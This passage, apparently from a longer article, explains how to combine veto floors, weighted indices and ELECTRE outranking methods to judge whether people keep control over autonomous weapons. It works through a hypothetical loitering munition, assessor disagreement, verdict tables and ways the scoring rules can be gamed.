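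*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* found limited agreement between ratings by ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and those of Cochrane authors using RoB 2. That doesn't show that the model was wrong, because people don't agree well on RoB 2 either. The article cites kappas from 0.19 to 0.63 between human assessors in different Cochrane reviews.

Nayak and colleagues accept the probe's unfavourable result. They regard the failing verdicts on real incidents as reproducible, and they call it an open question whether any usable system can pass. They have designed a test with people but have not run it. Eight to 15 experts in IHL, AI governance and military or cyber-emergency work would settle the weights over two rounds, and a separate panel would score cases to provide data for kappa and the intraclass correlation. For the test to be informative, the panel would need to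 score several systems close to the pass mark, since experts could agree perfectly that NotPetya fails and still split evenly on the defensive system.

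## Combining floors with a score and writing the verdict

An assessor can use floors and a total together. There are several such mixed rules, and they differ in what the total decides.

To compare them, suppose the makers of the loitering munition have added a recall signal that travels over a radio link an enemy can jam. An assessor scores the new version 0.3 on Override and 0.9 on the other four conditions. With Nayak and colleagues' weights, the four strong scores contribute 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 and Override contributes 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the total is 0.72. The munition passes an index with a pass mark of 0.70 but fails a veto with a floor of 0.6 because of its Override score.

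### Floors first, then a score

Under the simplest mixed rule, the assessor rejects any weapon that falls below the floor on any condition, then calculates a total only for the weapons that remain. The munition is rejected before it gets its total of 0.72, so nobody can rank it above a weapon that people can reliably stop. This rule keeps all the protection of the veto, and it keeps the index's ranking for approved weapons, which helps a commander who has to choose between two of them.

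In the second step, strengths can again offset weaknesses, but only above the floors. A weapon that scores 0.65 on Override and 1 on everything else totals 0.895, while one that scores 0.85 on every condition totals 0.85. A commander who expects heavy jamming might sensibly prefer the second for its higher Override score, so the ranking should come with the separate scores.

Some assessors may also want to set a pass mark for the total. If the mark is 0.70, a weapon that scores 0.65 on every condition clears all the floors but still fails. This rule rejects weapons that are barely adequate throughout, as the gun turret was, but it needs its own justification. If 0.6 really is enough on each condition, rejecting the 0.65 weapon is a false fail. One possible justification is that scores contain errors, so a weapon that scores close to every floor is probably below one of them in reality. Another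 is that the conditions depend on one another, so several modest weaknesses compound. Without such a reason, the assessor should use the total only for ranking.

### Critical and supporting conditions

A second rule sets floors only on the conditions that pass the necessity test and combines the rest in an index. AMSTAR 2 makes a similar split, but it counts weaknesses instead of adding scores.

Suppose the assessor treats Predict and Override as critical for this munition, and Understand, Time and Audit as supporting. The munition still fails on Override. Now suppose the makers fix the link, which raises Override to 0.8, but the log burns up with the warhead, which lowers Audit to 0.3. The supporting conditions have weights of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, so their total is

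(0.25 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3) / 0.45 = 0.77.

That score clears 0.70, so the munition passes, but it would have failed if every condition had a floor. Passing it is reasonable if investigators can trace a strike to a person without the log.

This rule is as strict as a veto on the critical conditions, but it lets strengths offset weaknesses among the others, as an index does. Assuming independent 10% errors, as before, an assessor using two floors wrongly fails 19% of sound weapons, compared with 41% for an assessor using five.

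The weak point is the classification of conditions. A ministry that wants the munition has a reason to argue that Override is only a supporting condition, and if it succeeds, Override no longer has a floor. The assessor should therefore classify the conditions before scoring and record each one's result in the necessity test.

### The veto threshold in ELECTRE

ELECTRE is a family of decision methods that grew out of the French researcher Bernard Roy's work in the 1960s. In these methods, one option counts as at least as good as another if enough criteria support that claim and no criterion opposes it too strongly. According to Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods*, governments and companies have used methods of this type to choose airport sites in Canada and manage nuclear waste in Belgium.

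Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, illustrate the second requirement with two options that they score out of 10:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second option | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The first option has the higher average because its three small leads outweigh its one large deficit, on the fourth criterion. Figueira and colleagues then set a *veto threshold* of 3 points. The first option trails by 3.1 on that criterion, so it cannot count as at least as good as the second, whatever it scores elsewhere.

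A weapons reviewer usually has nothing to compare the weapon with. The version called ELECTRE TRI avoids this difficulty because it compares each option with a fixed profile, and the assessor's floors can serve as the profile. In the simplest form, a weapon passes if

- the weights of the conditions on which it reaches the floor add up to at least a chosen level, λ, and
- its shortfall on every other condition is smaller than the veto threshold for that condition.

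The munition meets the floor for four conditions, whose weights add up to 0.70. If λ is 0.65, it has enough support. Its shortfall on Override is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so a veto threshold of 0.2 blocks it and a threshold of 0.4 lets it through.

As Bouyssou points out, the weights here work like votes, not rates of exchange. Raising Audit from 0.9 to 1 does not improve the munition's result, because Audit already counts in full. ELECTRE protects against large shortfalls, as the veto does, and tolerates small ones, as the index does.

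That tolerance is doubtful for a necessary condition. With a floor of 0.6 and a veto threshold of 0.2, the munition could pass with 0.41 on Override but not with 0.40, so the real floor is just above 0.40. If people lose control of the munition anywhere below 0.6, the threshold should be 0, which makes the method a plain veto. A larger threshold makes sense only if the assessor would like 0.6 but people need only 0.4 to keep control.

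Bouyssou describes a way to set the threshold by asking about imaginary cases. To adapt it to a weapon, the panel imagines a munition that is excellent on four conditions and as bad as possible on Override. If the panel would accept it, Override needs no veto. If not, the panel raises the Override score until it would accept the munition, then sets the veto threshold slightly above the remaining shortfall. The first question is almost the necessity test, and the later ones extend it to partial scores.

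There are more elaborate versions, which Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, sets out in detail. In these, opposition builds up gradually. Suppose that opposition on Override starts when the shortfall exceeds 0.1 and is complete at 0.4. The munition's shortfall of 0.3 is two-thirds of the way, so the opposition is 0.67. The method ignores opposition until it exceeds the support, here 0.70, so the munition keeps its full 0.70 and passes with λ at 0.65. If its Override score were 0.25, the opposition would be 0.83, and the result would be

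0.70 × (1 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.39,

which fails. The change comes at about 0.28, so the munition in effect faces a floor of 0.28 on Override, although the assessor wrote down 0.6. Few readers of a verdict could work that out.

Ersek Uyanık counts 26 settings in this version for five conditions and two outcomes, pass and fail. She knows of no rigorous method for getting them by questioning the decision-maker directly, so her thesis covers a simpler model, which specifies only which combinations of criteria are enough for a pass. Even this model has 168 possible versions for four criteria and more than two trillion for seven. An assessor who has shown that every condition is necessary doesn't have to search through them, because only the full set is enough.

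Figueira and colleagues say that the weights and veto thresholds have no "true value" and that analysts construct them with the decision-maker. This approach is sensible for choosing an airport site but suits a weapons review less well, because a floor that rests on IHL should not change with the preferences of the ministry that commissioned the review.

ELECTRE is also of little use to a researcher who wants one number per weapon. Figueira and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no method of this type assigned scores convincingly. *Electre-Score* (2019) has since proposed a scoring method.

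### Swapping one measure for another

The munition failed its floor because its link is unreliable. A link is only one way to keep control of the munition, so the assessor rewrites Override as the condition behind it, "can be stopped or limits itself". The makers add a timer that deactivates the munition after 20 minutes over a small area, and the assessor scores this 0.8 for flights over open desert. The total rises to 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.87, and the munition passes both the veto and the index.

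The timer makes up for the link because it does the same job when jamming stops the recall signal. Within the condition, the assessor takes the better of the two scores, 0.8, because a poor link does not make a good timer worse. Averaging them would give 0.55 and wrongly fail the munition. The 0.9 on Audit still does not make up for a low score on any other condition.

Taking the better score may be slightly too strict, since an operator whose link works could stop some attacks before the timer runs out. If trials show that the two measures together do better than the timer alone, the assessor can raise the score.

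Although it looks suspicious to rewrite a condition after a weapon has failed it, the change is justified here because the necessity test has the same result without this munition, as the example of the twenty-second missile over empty sea showed. The wider wording must then apply to every weapon. The same timer might still score only 0.3 near a town.

### When two assessors disagree

The 0.8 came from the makers' design documents. Suppose two assessors now watch the trials and score the condition separately. In strong wind, the munition sometimes drifts outside its area before the timer runs out. One assessor takes this seriously and gives 0.5. The other thinks such winds are rare and gives 0.7.

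The munition passes on the index with either assessor's scores, with totals of 0.78 and 0.84, so a reader who saw only the totals would not suspect any dispute. Under the veto, it fails on one assessor's score and passes on the other's. The average of those two scores is 0.6, which just meets the floor, but the verdict would depend on which third assessor the ministry asked, since a score of 0.55 would lower the average to 0.58 and a score of 0.65 would raise it to 0.62.

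The verdict should therefore be "not established", which keeps the munition out of service for now. The standard deviation of 0.14 is a rough estimate because it comes from only two scores, but it puts their average well inside any reasonable undecided band. "Failed" would be wrong, because nobody has shown that the munition exceeds its limits too often.

The two assessors agree about what happened but differ over how much the wind matters, so a third opinion would be a poor way to settle the question. Weather records for the area and more trials in strong wind would help. A rule against launching above a certain wind speed would also help, since it might let both assessors score the munition above the floor.

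### What the written verdict contains

A verdict on the munition could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Not established for flights over open desert |
| Lowest score | Can be stopped or limits itself: 0.5 and 0.7 (floor 0.6) |
| Other scores | Understand, Predict, Time and Audit: 0.9 each (floor 0.6) |
| Rule | The munition must reach every floor. The panel fixed the floors before the trials. |
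| Evidence | Timer and link: trials that both assessors watched, some in strong wind. Other conditions: the makers' tests, which the ministry repeated in part. |
| Assessors | Two, scoring separately. They differed by 0.2 on the lowest condition and by less than 0.05 on the others. |
| Uses covered | Flights of up to 20 minutes against one type of radar, in a marked area of desert. No finding for towns. |
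| What would settle it | More trials in strong wind, or a wind limit for launches |

The lowest score comes first because it decides the verdict, and readers in a hurry may not reach the rest. If the floors differ, the condition with the smallest margin over its floor should come first. Near a town, for instance, Override might have a floor of 0.95, so a score of 0.9 would fail even if another condition passed with a lower score.

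The table leaves out the total because only one munition is under review, so there is nothing to rank. A researcher who does publish a total should also publish its components. The OECD handbook treats going "back to the details" as a separate step in building an index, and shows how to break a total down with bar charts, spider diagrams and colours.

The evidence should be specific enough for someone else to check. Article 36 asks for the weapon's design purpose and technical specifications, performance data from sufficiently realistic tests, and the command and accountability arrangements around it. It also suggests asking which objects and people, besides the intended targets, would match the target description. For the munition, that means testing it against weather and airport radars as well as the military type. Without such tests, there is little evidence for the 0.9 on Predict.

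A simple pass or fail may also be too coarse for the people who have to act on it. Figueira and colleagues give an example of four categories for sorting options:

- not advised
- advised only after significant modifications
- advised only after slight modifications
- always advised

A reviewer could use these for weapons whose scores are clear. "Not established" should be kept separate from the list because it describes the evidence, not the weapon. For example, a munition with untested software may need no modification.

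The entry on uses matters most after the review. A manufacturer can get a weapon approved for a narrow use and then sell it for a wider one. If the verdict states the approved area, flight time and type of target, an officer who receives the munition for use near a town can see that it isn't approved for that.

### How people can game the rules

The easiest way to raise a total is to add conditions that the weapon is sure to meet. Suppose jamming turns out to be worse than expected and the original munition, without its timer, scores 0.2 on Override. Its total is then 0.69, just below the mark. Its makers propose a sixth condition, that crews have a printed manual, with a weight of 0.10. The munition scores 1 on it, and the other weights shrink by a tenth. The total becomes 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.72, so the munition passes without having changed.

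If every weapon scores 1 on the new condition, adding it is exactly the same as lowering the pass mark. With a weight of u for the new condition, an old mark of m falls to

(m − u) / (1 − u).

Here that is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.67. An assessor can check a score by making this calculation and asking whether anyone would have openly agreed to the lower mark. The veto does not need this check, because passing an easy condition never makes up for failing another.

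A useful further check is to drop each condition in turn and see whether the verdict changes. Nayak and colleagues did this for their twelve cases, and no verdict changed. By contrast, the munition that scored 0.3 on Override fails without Understand, because its total falls from 0.72 to 0.66. Its pass therefore depended on a condition that has nothing to do with the link.

Manufacturers can game a veto by widening a condition. "Can be stopped" became "can be stopped or limits itself" for a good reason, but someone may next propose adding "or has passed extensive testing", and then "or has a trained crew". If such additions continue, every weapon will eventually meet the condition and the floor will have no effect.

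One check is to ask, for each measure on the list, whether people could still limit the weapon's effects if it had only that measure. The timer passes this check for a weapon used over desert. Extensive testing fails it, because a well-tested munition with no timer and no working link can still hit a truck that arrives late. Another check is to require the panel to describe a realistic weapon that would fail the condition. If the panel cannot think of one, the condition is too broad.

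Even good alternatives increase the risk of a false pass, because the assessor takes the best score among them. If an assessor wrongly accepts an inadequate measure 10% of the time, the chance of accepting at least one of three inadequate measures is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Makers should therefore name in advance the measure they rely on, and the trials should concentrate on that one.

Merging two conditions is harder to spot. If someone combines Override and Audit into "accountable control" and averages their scores, the munition gets (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6 and meets the floor. The high Audit score has made up for the low Override score, which the veto was supposed to prevent. Two items belong in one condition only if each can replace the other, so Override and Audit should stay separate because a log cannot stop an attack.
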